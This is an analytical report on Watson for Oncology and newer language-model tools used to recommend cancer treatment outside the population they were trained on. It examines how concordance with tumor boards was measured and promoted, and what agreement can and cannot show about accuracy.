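# Medical decision-support AI used outside the population it was trained on: agreement with clinicians, transfer, reliance and liability

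## Decision-support systems and how one trained in New York came to be used abroad

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a recommendation or risk estimate for a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. The simplest are digital flowcharts. Others use machine learning, in which engineers collect past cases, attach an answer to each, and fit a statistical rule that links the two. The rule reflects the patients and available drugs in the place the cases came from, and the habits of the doctors who supplied the answers. These influences remain when a hospital in another country installs the software. The best-documented case is Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments. IBM built it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it mostly to hospitals outside the United States.

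How much influence a decision-support system has depends on its user. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, distinguish delegating advice to a system from delegating the decision itself. They point out that a hospital can choose any arrangement between the two, from giving the output very little weight to letting it determine the decision.

A treatment recommender such as Watson for Oncology returns an action, such as a particular chemotherapy, an operation, or no treatment for now. A risk model returns a probability, such as the chance that a patient on a ward will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Risk estimates can be checked against what later happens to patients. Of a thousand patients with an estimated risk of 10 percent, about a hundred should fall ill. Recommendations are harder to check, because each patient receives one course of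 treatment and nobody observes what another would have done. Researchers have therefore mostly compared the system's advice with what doctors chose. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), a team from IBM and Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, acknowledged in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* that this method is weak, because oncology lacks a high-quality gold standard for the preferred treatment and doctors' decisions are not always optimal.

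In cancer care, specialists often meet as a tumor board, which many hospitals call a multidisciplinary team, to agree on a patient's treatment. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the board at the Second Xiangya Hospital in Changsha, which includes oncologists, radiation oncologists, surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and palliative care specialists. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) list heavy caseloads, short meetings and decision fatigue among the things that make boards' recommendations worse.

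Boards work from treatment guidelines, which are published recommendations, usually national, on which treatment suits which patients. The relevant American guidelines come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centers, which revised its lung cancer guideline nine times in 2017. National guidelines can differ in details that decide how a patient is treated. After surgery for stage II colon cancer, which has not reached the lymph nodes, doctors consider chemotherapy if the patient has certain high-risk features. One is that the pathologist examined too few nodes to be confident that the cancer has not reached them. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) gives the NCCN threshold as 12 nodes. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (Keikes,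 Medlock and colleagues, 2018) gives the Dutch threshold as 10, so a patient with 11 examined nodes is high-risk on this criterion under the American guideline but not under the Dutch one.

### How Watson for Oncology produced its advice

Watson began as a question-answering computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. By 2013, Memorial Sloan Kettering was using its de-identified patient records to prepare a version for lung and breast cancer, according to the ASCO Post's *IBM's Watson Goes Through Basic Training in Oncology*. The trade magazine MM&M reported that the first three years of the partnership took about 15,000 hours of work, in which the team loaded thousands of patient cases and 12 million pages of medical literature.

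Watson's recommendations came entirely from training by a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors, according to a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished as Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Figures like these suggest instead that the system read the literature and drew its own conclusions, an idea IBM's marketing encouraged. STAT sat in on a bladder cancer session with five IBM engineers and three oncologists, in which the doctors went through clinical scenarios and decided which treatments the system should recommend in each. They had little evidence for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, but had to choose anyway. Later sessions would add real Sloan Kettering cases to reinforce the pattern, although IBM documents that STAT saw afterwards described training on hypothetical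 patients, as Morris (2018) reported in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*.

Each training case paired a list of patient attributes with a label giving the treatment that the New York specialists favored. Suwanvecho and colleagues describe these cases as the system's source of ground truth. The breast cancer module alone had 270 attributes, from family history and other illnesses to genetic profile and organ function. IBM kept the scoring formula confidential. The health informatics researcher Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, examined the online appendix of an Indian study and concluded that the system's core might be an ordinary statistical classifier, which takes in a coded description of the patient and outputs treatments.

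The labels recorded the doctors' preferences and did not reflect whether the patients in the training cases lived or died. Di Nucci and colleagues repeat a different account, in which statistics on disease-free survival determine the ranking. Clinicians could see survival figures beside a treatment, but STAT's account deserves more weight on how treatments were ranked, since its reporters watched the doctors set the order. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, told them the hospital had a "very unapologetic bias" based on long experience with patients.

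For each treatment option, the system searched journals, textbooks and the NCCN guidelines for material that fitted the patient, and attached it as evidence. A separate process produced the recommendation, so the attached articles might not support it. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in Busan, told STAT that the system sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Kang normally kept taxanes for patients whose cancer had reached them, and the study attached as evidence was about those patients. Nothing on the screen explained the choice, which is why Keikes and colleagues call the system a "black box". Users of Oncoguide, a Dutch program that encodes the national guideline as decision trees, can trace which branch led to the advice.

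### One patient, from data entry to advice

Mrs. Seo, an invented patient aged 64, is being treated at Gil Medical Center in Incheon, South Korea. A surgeon has removed a stage II tumor from her colon. The tumor had blocked her bowel and cancer cells had entered nearby vessels, both of which are high-risk features. The laboratory also reports high microsatellite instability, a sign that the tumor's cells have lost part of their ability to repair DNA. Her doctors must decide whether she needs chemotherapy.

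Someone first has to turn the patient's record into data. Kim and colleagues list inputs from Gil that include age, sex, medical history, stage, earlier chemotherapy, the number of lymph nodes examined, invasion of vessels and nerves, mutations in two genes, and microsatellite status. IBM advertised software that could extract such details from free text, but OncLive's *IBM Seeks Niche for Watson for Oncology* reported that many oncologists were still typing them in by hand in 2019 because a link to the hospital's record system cost too much. At Bumrungrad, nurses typed them in and an oncologist checked the entries. In the Dutch test, the first colon cancer case took ten minutes to enter, but after twenty cases it took about a minute and a half. Coiera thought this human step deserved more attention. The people who find and code the relevant facts may be doing the harder part of the work,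 and two of them may code the same patient differently.

The user then clicks a button marked "Ask Watson", and within a minute a list of treatments appears in three colors. Green means "recommended", backed by strong evidence. Amber means "for consideration", a suitable alternative that the oncologist may choose on clinical judgment. Red means "not recommended", because of a contraindication or strong evidence against it. Each option comes with related literature and information on side effects. Some patients get no list because the system doesn't cover their type of case, as happened with 33 of the 182 lung cancer patients whom Liu and colleagues studied.

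For Mrs. Seo, the green option is surveillance, which means regular check-ups and no chemotherapy. Kim and colleagues report that the system recommended this for stage II patients with high microsatellite instability, whatever their other risk factors, but that most clinicians might prescribe them chemotherapy, such as the three-drug combination FOLFOX. The Dutch guideline advises against chemotherapy for these tumors. The board in Incheon may well disagree with the system's recommendation for her, while a doctor in Amsterdam would agree with it. The Gil team showed patients both rankings, explained its reasons, and made the final decision itself.

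### The spread and the end of the product

IBM planned to start with the major American cancer centers and then go to countries with far fewer oncologists per patient, according to its research chief, John Kelly, in the ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care*. The plan largely failed in the US, where STAT in 2017 counted two hospitals that had adopted the system.

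Hospitals in several Asian countries adopted Watson for Oncology. Gil became the first in South Korea to deploy it, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *IBM Watson diagnoses cancer patients in South Korean hospital*, and its tumor board was using it by November 2016. When Gil signed, Bumrungrad and the Manipal hospital in India had already adopted the system and 21 Chinese hospitals planned to, according to NS Medical Devices. Pusan National University Hospital followed in January 2017, which Korea Biomedical Review's *Hospital introduces oncology, genomics for 1st time in Korea* (2017) linked to the loss of local patients to Seoul. China got the system in March 2017. About eighteen months later, Liu and colleagues reported its use at more than 70 Chinese institutions and with more than 10,000 patients.

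The worldwide totals need some care, since they do not all count the same thing:

| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About the end of 2016 | more than 30 | hospitals and health systems using Watson for Oncology, by IBM's count |
| 2017 | more than 50 | hospitals on five continents with agreements to use it, according to STAT |
| Mid-2018 | more than 150 | hospitals in 11 countries, from IBM's website as cited by Keikes and colleagues |
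| July 2018 | 230 | hospitals using IBM's oncology or genomics products, from IBM's statement in Morris |

IBM reported the last figure alongside a count of 84,000 patients, again for the oncology and genomics products combined. The last figure is therefore an upper limit for Watson for Oncology, and the 150 on IBM's website is the safer number for that product alone.

Konyang University Hospital in Daejeon adopted Watson for Oncology in April 2017. About two years later, Korea Biomedical Review described the system as quickly losing popularity in South Korea's hospitals. IBM was still promoting it in 2019, when it covered 13 cancers and the company and its partners presented 22 studies of it at the main American oncology congress. On January 21, 2022, IBM agreed to sell healthcare data and analytics assets from its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, according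 to the law firm Cravath's *IBM’s Sale of Healthcare Data and Analytics Assets to Francisco Partners* (2022). The buyer completed the purchase that summer and named the new company Merative, Imaging Technology News (2022) reported. AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* names products including imaging software, research databases and a drug-information tool, but not Watson for Oncology. The sale shows when IBM retreated from the business, but not exactly when it stopped supporting the oncology product.

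Other systems now raise the same problems. Wu and colleagues found 59 studies of software that advises on cancer treatment, of which 26 concern Watson for Oncology and 15 test large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Ten of those 15 used 30 cases or fewer, and because the search closed in February 2025, the models they tested are several generations old. A general-purpose language model isn't tied to one hospital, so it is harder to tell whose practice its advice reflects. Risk models are also becoming more common. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (2026) describes models that sort patients by the chance that their cancer will return or spread, which helps clinicians judge who needs further therapy. Hospitals use similar models to watch for sepsis. These estimates influence treatment almost as strongly as recommendations do, and they are also based on data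 from other patients.

Mrs. Seo's case raises questions that remain unsettled. If her board chose surveillance, its agreement with the system would show that doctors in Incheon and New York think alike about a patient like her, but would leave open whether the advice is good. If the board chose FOLFOX, the disagreement could come from an error in Incheon, an error in New York, or a real difference between the two places in patients, guidelines or insurance. A hospital needs to know how much of the system's advice is still sound in Incheon. It is also unclear who would be responsible if a less experienced doctor deferred to the system and her cancer returned: the doctor, the hospital that bought the software, or the company that sold it.

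## Studies of agreement between the system and clinicians

Researchers measured how often Watson for Oncology agreed with doctors by entering patients' cases into the system, comparing its list of treatments with the doctors' choices, and reporting the percentage of matches, which they called concordance. Published figures range from 12 percent to 100 percent. Much of that range comes from differences between cancers and countries, and some comes from how the researchers counted matches.

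### How researchers count a match

Suppose a study covers N patients. For G of them, the doctors' choice appears among the system's green "recommended" options. For another A, it appears among the amber "for consideration" options. Then:

strict concordance = G / N

broad concordance = (G + A) / N

Strict concordance counts only the options the system marks green, while broad concordance also counts amber ones, and the gap between the two is often large. At Gil Medical Center, Kim and colleagues compared the system's advice with the tumor board's choice for 69 patients with colorectal cancer. The board chose a green option for 32 patients, an amber one for 28, and a treatment that the system marked red or didn't list for the other nine. Strict concordance was therefore 46.4 percent and broad concordance 87.0 percent. (The paper's conclusion misprints the broad figure as 88.4 percent.) The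 board's choices fitted the American NCCN guideline for 97.1 percent of patients, and the system's green options did so for 88.4 percent. The board and the system mostly followed the same guideline but differed on the first choice for more than half the patients, because the guideline allows several drug combinations.

Researchers also have to decide how to count patients who get no list of treatments. Liu and colleagues left out the 33 such patients in Changsha and found matches for 98 of the other 149, or 65.8 percent. Counting the 33 as failures to match would have lowered the figure to 53.8 percent. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system should consider the lower figure, since those 33 patients also need treatment.

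Agreement also depends on how finely treatments are classified. Kim, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and lung cancer treatment decision*, studied 405 patients at Chonnam National University Hwasun Hospital in South Korea. They sorted treatments into four types: surgery, radiotherapy, chemotherapy combined with radiotherapy, and drugs alone. Although they accepted only green options, they found 92.4 percent concordance overall and 100 percent for metastatic cancer, which has spread to other organs. The board and the system could choose different drugs for a patient and still count as agreeing. The researchers say they couldn't compare drug combinations because the system suggested many at once and the options changed quickly.

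*Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of 31 studies by Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023), reports a much lower figure for metastatic lung cancer. In one study of 310 patients with the non-small-cell type, strict concordance was 34.5 percent and broad concordance was 85.2 percent. The strict figure is so low that the study is very unlikely to have counted every drug treatment as the same answer.

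The result also depends on whose choices the researchers use. Some compare the system with a tumor board, some with individual oncologists, and some with the treatment the patient actually received, which may reflect cost or a refusal. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, used 88 breast cancer cases from a New Jersey center. Three breast cancer specialists there gave 223 opinions on them, 87.9 percent of which matched a green or amber option. The researchers then looked up the most common treatment for similar patients in a database covering 30 American cancer centers. The system marked this treatment green or amber in 80.7 percent of the 88 cases and red in 19.3 percent.

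One of the three specialists had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering five years earlier. She chose a green option 84 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the other two. We would expect this if the system reproduced its trainers' habits, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.1).

### The Manipal study

The best-known agreement figure, 93 percent, comes from the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Center in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) covers 638 breast cancers for which the hospital's tumor board had recommended treatment between 2014 and 2016. The researchers ran the same cases through the system in 2016. In the first comparison, the board's choice was a green option in 46 percent of cases and a green or amber one in 73 percent.

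The board then reconsidered only the roughly 170 cases of disagreement. After this second review, the green options matched in 62 percent of cases, and the green and amber options together matched in 93 percent. The abstract gives only the 93 percent figure.

A second review was sensible because some of the board's decisions dated from 2014, while the system gave its advice in 2016. If a new drug or guideline had appeared in between, the system could recommend something the board could not have chosen. Counting such cases as disagreements would make the agreement rate partly reflect changes in treatment since the board's decision.

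Coiera objected that the second review covered only the disagreements, so it could raise the agreement figure but not lower it. The authors' reason applies equally to the cases they did not review again. If treatment had changed enough to overturn most of the disputed decisions, it had probably changed for some of the other patients too.

About 466 cases matched at first, and the second review added about 127. If the board had also reconsidered the 466 and come to disagree with the system on one in ten, the final figure would have been about 86 percent. If it had come to disagree on one in four, the figure would have been about 75 percent, almost the same as before the second review. The true rate is unknown. Coiera proposed repeating the experiment with the board reconsidering every case, and thought that until this was done, 73 percent was the only broad figure a reader could reasonably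 use.

Reports from December 2016, when Somashekhar first presented the study, give some idea of where the board changed its mind. *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test* (Hagen, 2016) reports that the board changed its decision in 63 percent of the disputed cases, which fits the rise in concordance from 73 to 90 percent that Somashekhar announced at the time. Hagen also gives concordance of nearly 80 percent for non-metastatic cancers and 45 percent for metastatic ones. These figures can't average 90 percent, so they must come from the first comparison.

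In the published paper, concordance for metastatic (stage IV) breast cancer is 86 percent. The board had apparently changed its decision for a large share of these patients. New drugs may explain this, or the board may never have had a settled view of such difficult cases. If the board had also reconsidered a sample of the metastatic cases where it had agreed with the system, the researchers could have begun to tell these explanations apart.

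The second review may also not have been fully independent. The abstract describes it as blinded, which should mean that the board did not know what the system had advised. Yet according to Hagen, the authors said that the system's recommendations often led the board to reconsider its decisions. Even without seeing the advice, doctors who receive only disputed cases may guess why they are reviewing them again.

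Coiera also objected that the study excluded four types of breast cancer (colloid, adenocystic, tubular and secretory) because the system had not been trained on them, so the result doesn't cover all breast cancers, and that the abstract doesn't mention this limit. Another objection was that two oncology fellows coded the records by hand and nobody tested how well their coding agreed.

The paper also doesn't report how many amber options the system usually listed. A match is fairly impressive if there are only two, but a list of ten would probably include the doctors' choice anyway. Coiera suggested reporting how far down the list the doctors' choice typically appeared, and summarized the result as the system and the doctors choosing the same treatment in 46 percent of cases, for a subset of breast cancers at one hospital.

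### Pooled results

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, South Korea and India, with 2,463 patients. It reports broad concordance of 81.5 percent and strict concordance of 52.7 percent. The broad figure covers only eight of the studies and 1,807 patients, because one Korean study of 656 colon cancer patients didn't separate amber matches from disagreements.

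The broad figure has two further problems. Zhou and colleagues report that 1,473 of the 1,807 cases matched, but their matches by stage add up to 1,522, or 84.2 percent. More seriously, the meta-analysis uses concordance after the second review for the Manipal patients, who make up over a third of the total. Using the first comparison instead would lower the pooled figure by about seven percentage points.

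Broad concordance was highest for breast cancer, at 89.0 percent, and lowest for stomach cancer, at 57.9 percent. For colorectal cancer it was 91.2 percent in stages I to III and 74.8 percent in stage IV. For lung cancer it was higher in stage IV, at 90.8 percent, than in the earlier stages, at 63.0 percent. When all cancers were combined, the difference between stages was not statistically significant.

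Oehring and colleagues covered more studies and more systems. Their 31 studies included 16,472 patients, and 23 of the studies concern Watson for Oncology. In their analysis by stage, which used 18 of the studies, agreement was 72.7 percent for stages I and II and 73.4 percent for stages III and IV, well below the 81.5 percent in the earlier meta-analysis. Only three studies followed patients forward in time, and the reviewers did not separately check study quality.

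The two reviews seem to contradict each other on breast cancer. Zhou and colleagues found more agreement in less advanced cancers, while Oehring and colleagues found 72.8 percent agreement in stages I and II and 84.1 percent in stages III and IV. Much of the difference probably comes from how the reviews grouped stage III, where several breast cancer studies found agreement above 90 percent. Zhou and colleagues put stage III with the earlier stages, while Oehring and colleagues put it with stage IV.

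The individual studies vary far more than these averages suggest. The table shows some of those that report both forms of concordance for Watson for Oncology:

| Cancer and country | Patients | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, India, first comparison | 638 | 46% | 73% |
| Breast, India, after second review | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Breast, China, chemotherapy decisions | 1,301 | 25.1% | 69.4% |
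| Breast, China, treatment after surgery | 302 with the next row | 57.5% | 77.0% |
| Breast, China, metastatic | 302 with the row above | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Colorectal, South Korea | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Lung, China | 149 | 42.3% | 65.8% |
| Stomach, South Korea | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Cervix, China | 246 | 41.5% | 72.8% |

The broad figure is at least 1.5 times the strict one in all but one of these rows, and more than double in two. Readers who see only "concordance" in a headline can't tell which figure it refers to. Results also vary widely, both for the same cancer and between cancers. A Chinese study of seven cancers found broad concordance of 96 percent for ovarian cancer but 12 percent for stomach cancer, for which it had only 42 patients. Differences in guidelines and available drugs account for some of the low figures. But agreement varied even in New York. Hagen mentions two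 earlier comparisons with Memorial Sloan Kettering's own oncologists, one with 90 percent agreement and the other with 50 percent.

Some systems built directly on a guideline also had high concordance. Oehring and colleagues report 78.8 to 88.9 percent for the Dutch program Oncoguide, depending on the cancer. For OncoDoc2, a French program for breast cancer, agreement was 72.9 percent when the board worked without it and 93.4 percent when the board used it. The higher figure partly reflects the program's influence, because doctors who see its advice may change their choice to match.

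*A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology* (Draulis, Rhee and colleagues, 2020) pooled nine breast cancer studies with 4,427 patients. The system agreed with tumor boards in 90.7 percent of cases and with individual clinicians in 59.9 percent. The authors, who included IBM staff, described both figures as high. They suggested that boards follow evidence and guidelines more closely than individual doctors do, and took the difference as a sign that decision support has a role.

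Their data can't support that explanation. Of the 1,528 patients in the tumor board studies, 1,258 come from two Indian studies led by Somashekhar. Of the 2,899 patients in the studies of individual clinicians, 1,997 come from a single Chinese study with 55 percent concordance. So the comparison is largely between India and China, and it includes the 93 percent concordance reported from Manipal.

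### How IBM used the figures

In December 2016, IBM's deputy chief health officer wrote in IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* that agreement at Manipal had risen from 73 percent to 90 percent. The post presents the rise as proof that the system had kept up with the science. That may be part of the explanation, but reviewing only the cases where the doctors and the system disagreed would tend to raise agreement even if the doctors changed their minds at random. On the 45 percent agreement for metastatic cancer, the post says that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that the doctors had often overridden well-reasoned recommendations because of a patient's circumstances. Somashekhar told Hagen that the study was not designed to find out why the recommendations differed, or whose were better.

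The trade press mostly reported the higher figure. *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* (Monegain, 2016) gave 90 percent as the result and attributed the 73 percent to "a separate, retrospective analysis", but the 73 percent came from the first comparison for the same 638 patients.

IBM's June 2017 press release *ASCO 2017 : Des cliniciens présentent de nouvelles preuves* appeared in French with the English original below. The English headline says that the system matched tumor boards "in up to 96% of cases". That figure was for lung cancer at Manipal and was the highest of several. Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* shows that it came from 112 patients. The French summary reports a match in *more than* 96 percent of cases and doesn't mention lung cancer, so it wrongly presents the highest result for one cancer as a minimum for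 all cancers.

The same release includes Gil's 73 percent match for high-risk colon cancer but omits the hospital's 49 percent match for stomach cancer, which came from 185 patients. It also repeats the 90 percent match from Manipal without mentioning the second review. IBM did report the stomach cancer result in *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, a blog post on why such studies matter, which attributes the result to local guidelines and the drugs available.

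Andrew Norden, an IBM executive who co-wrote the Manipal paper, similarly told Fierce Biotech that the high rates were "reassuring" and that the low one meant hospitals needed a version customized to their country. Business Insider added that the results were in line with IBM's expectations, because a system that always agreed with doctors would add little. Each remark is reasonable by itself, but together they leave no result that could count against the product. High agreement is treated as a reason to trust the system, low agreement as a reason to customize it, and anything in between as evidence that it has something to add.

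IBM and its customers also produced most of the evidence. The STAT investigation in Scientific American found that, as of 2017, every study but one came from a paying customer, had IBM employees as authors, or both. The Manipal paper had eleven authors, four of whom worked for IBM or had retired from it. The New Jersey study had authors from IBM and from Cota, the company that supplied its database. These ties don't make the numbers false, and Chonnam National University Hwasun Hospital's lung cancer study, which the hospital funded itself and whose authors declared no conflicts of interest, reported one of the highest agreement figures.

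A bigger worry is that hospitals with poor results had less reason to publish them. STAT reported on a Danish study, unpublished at the time, in which the system agreed with doctors about 33 percent of the time. The hospital decided not to buy the system. Neither pooled analysis includes any Danish study.

### Language models compared with tumor boards

Researchers now test large language models in the same way. They give a model a description of the patient, ask for a treatment, and compare the answer with the board's decision. The samples are still small, as they were in most of the studies Wu and colleagues reviewed.

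*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026), one of the larger new studies, covers cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. Several models agreed with the board in roughly 60 to 70 percent of cases. But 77 of the board's 107 decisions were for chemotherapy, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board's type of treatment in 72 percent of cases. The models also worked from structured case summaries, so, as at Manipal, someone had already found the relevant facts. The researchers acknowledge that a summary may omit things that influenced the board.

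Agreement can also vary a good deal between models given the same task. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (2026), one of two widely used models agreed substantially with the board, while the other gave more cautious advice and agreed less often. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026) compares Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model from Google, with MedGemma, a model specialized for medicine. Gemini agreed with the board more often, but the researchers had given only Gemini access to treatment guidelines. They acknowledge that this made the comparison uneven, so the result could reflect the guidelines, the models, or both.

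*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (2026) improves on most of the Watson studies by judging both ChatGPT and the tumour board against an outside standard, the German guidelines. Among 30 patients who had had surgery, both followed the guidelines fully in 17 cases. There was only one case in which ChatGPT departed from them in a major way while the board followed them fully. The two tended to depart from the guidelines on the same patients, which suggests that those cases were hard or left room for discretion. However, two sides can both follow a guideline and still choose different treatments, as the colorectal cancer study of Kim and colleagues illustrates.

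Another way to improve the design is to have the board decide before it sees the AI's advice. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026) describes a test of this during a hospital's regular meetings. The board discussed each of 17 patients as usual and reached a decision. It then saw advice from two models small enough to run on local computers, Google's gemma-3-12b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and could revise its decision if the advice seemed useful.

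The definition of a match mattered as much here as it had for Watson for Oncology. Gemma agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure or relieve symptoms in 16 of 17 cases, but on which treatment to give first in only 6. The OpenAI model agreed on the aim in 10 cases and on the first treatment in 7. With so few patients, Gemma's 35 percent agreement on the first treatment is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14 to 62 percent. Both models were far less capable than the leading ones at the end of 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to what a hospital would get now.

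In one case, the board substantially revised its plan after a model's advice drew attention to a follow-up examination that nobody had yet done. This was probably the most useful advice in the study, but counting matches with the board's original decision would score it as a disagreement or leave it out.

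## What agreement can and cannot prove

IBM and several of its customers went from the finding that Watson for Oncology agreed with experts to the conclusion that its advice was reliable. That step needs four premises:

1. The experts' choices are mostly right.
2. The system's advice matches those choices for most patients.
3. It matches them because the system tells patients apart, and not because it repeats the most common answer.
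4. Later patients resemble those in the study.

A concordance study measures how often the AI's advice matches the experts' choices, but it does not test whether those choices were right. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration advises test makers to report accuracy only if they compared their test with a reference standard, meaning the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. Otherwise, they should report only agreement, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. Google Research gives the same advice for medical AI models.

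Di Nucci and colleagues suggest that, for treatment advice, a randomized trial in similar patients is the closest thing to an independent standard. But many cancer patients have no trial that fits them, and applying a trial's average result to one person still takes clinical judgment.

### Four scenarios

Two members of that team, Aaro Tupasela and Ezio Di Nucci, examined what agreement could mean in four scenarios, which differ in whether the AI and the clinicians agree and in who is right. Mrs. Seo, the invented colon cancer patient from Incheon, can stand in for their unnamed patients.

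Suppose her board and the system both recommend surveillance. If surveillance is the better course, the system has confirmed the board's choice but has not improved her care. If chemotherapy would have been better, she gets the worse treatment, the board becomes more confident in its choice, and IBM's engineers count her case as a success.

Now suppose the board chooses chemotherapy while the system recommends surveillance. To help the patient, the board must give up its own judgment if the system is right, and ignore the system if its own choice is right. It has to decide which is right, but it can't do so from the disagreement alone. Di Nucci and colleagues mention a further possibility, that both are wrong in different ways.

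Tupasela and Di Nucci conclude that concordance doesn't measure what happens to patients, and that studies following patients over time would be better evidence. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared concordance with survival by following 235 patients with stomach cancer in Qingdao, China. Patients whose treatment matched a green or amber option survived for 30.0 months on average, and the others for 16.4 months. After adjustment for stage and two tumor characteristics, the matched patients' risk of death was still about 63 percent lower.

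There is a simpler explanation for this result than that the system's advice helped patients live longer. Patients with straightforward disease tend to have an obvious treatment, on which the board and the system agree, and they also live longer. The matched group did have less advanced cancer; 38 percent had the most extensive spread to lymph nodes, compared with 52 percent of the others. The adjustment didn't include lymph node spread as a separate factor. The unmatched patients all received something other than what the system advised, so no one observed how they would have fared on its advice.

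### How far agreement limits accuracy

If we know how often the clinicians are right, we can use agreement to set limits on the AI's accuracy. Lam and Stork derived such limits for software tested against fallible human labels in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (2003). For treatment advice, we can find the limits by simple counting.

Assume for now that each patient has exactly one best treatment and that the system names one treatment. Let p be the share of patients for whom the clinicians choose the best treatment, and c the concordance. The share for whom the system names the best treatment then has these limits:

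lowest = p + c − 1 (or 0, if that is negative)

highest = 1 − |p − c|

The system's accuracy is lowest when all the clinicians' mistakes, a share of 1 − p, fall among the matches. The system is then right only in the remaining matches, a share of c − (1 − p) = p + c − 1, and wrong every time it disagrees, because the clinicians are right in those cases.

The system's highest possible accuracy is 1 − |p − c|. If it agrees with the clinicians more often than they are right (c > p), it must share their mistakes for at least c − p of the patients. If it agrees less often than they are right (c < p), it must depart from their correct choices for at least p − c of the patients. In either case, it could be right for everyone else.

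Suppose clinicians are right for 80 of 100 patients. At 93 percent concordance, the figure from Manipal's second comparison, the system disagrees with them about seven patients. The system is right for 73 patients if the clinicians were right about all seven, and for 87 if it corrected seven of their mistakes.

Manipal's first concordance figure for green options alone, 46 percent, would put the system's accuracy between 26 and 66 percent. To reach 66, the system would have to be right in all 46 matches and in all 20 cases the clinicians got wrong. Even then it would be much less accurate than the clinicians.

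More generally, on these assumptions, a system must be less accurate than the clinicians whenever c is below 2p − 1, which is 60 percent here. No level of agreement can prove that it is more accurate, because p + c − 1 can never be larger than p.

The 93 percent figure measures broad concordance, so it applies to the whole list of green and amber options. That list can contain both the clinicians' mistaken choice and the best treatment, so the upper limit of 87 no longer holds. The lower limit of 73 still holds, but it means only that the list included the best treatment for at least 73 patients, and a doctor would still have to pick it out.

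The FDA's guidance gives an invented example in which a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people. The older test is right about 205 of the 220, and the two tests disagree on nine, so the new test must be right about between 196 and 214. A reference standard then shows that the new test is right about 212, which makes it more accurate than the older one. Both tests give the same wrong result for seven people, and nobody could have identified those seven by comparing the tests only with each other.

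### Several acceptable treatments

The assumption that each patient has one best treatment is often false in cancer care. In Qingdao, 55 of the 235 patients received SOX, a chemotherapy combination that the system didn't offer. Tian and colleagues cite research that found SOX about as safe and effective as a similar combination that the system did offer. They calculate that broad concordance would have been 77.9 percent instead of 54.5 percent if the system had listed SOX as a reasonable alternative, but the quality of the patients' care would have been the same.

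We can allow for this by letting p be the share of patients for whom the clinicians choose an *acceptable* treatment, and asking how often the system also recommends an acceptable one. The lower limit stays the same, but the upper limit changes because the system can now disagree with clinicians who are right and still be right itself. It is certain to be wrong only where it repeats a clinician's unacceptable choice.

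| Clinicians right (p) | Concordance (c) | System right, if one treatment is best | System right, if several are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 73–87% | 73–87% |
| 80% | 46% | 26–66% | 26–100% |

High concordance is as informative as before, but we can now infer very little from low concordance. A system that agrees with the doctors for fewer than half their patients may be poor, or it may give acceptable advice every time. This partly supports IBM's habit of explaining away low figures, but only where somebody has checked that the system's alternatives were acceptable.

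### When nobody knows how often the experts are right

All these calculations require a value for p, which concordance studies don't usually provide. Without it, 93 percent concordance is compatible with any level of accuracy. Even perfect agreement would show only that the system has the same accuracy as the clinicians, and would leave the accuracy of both unknown.

Disagreement is a little more informative than agreement. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, points out that two experts who disagree on a test can't both be completely right, but complete agreement doesn't rule out any possible scores. If each patient has one best treatment, the limits above imply that the average of the clinicians' accuracy and the system's can't exceed (1 + c)/2, where c is the concordance rate. At 46 percent concordance that is 73 percent,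 so at least one of the two must have an error rate of 27 percent or more. The calculation doesn't show which one, and it fails if several treatments are acceptable.

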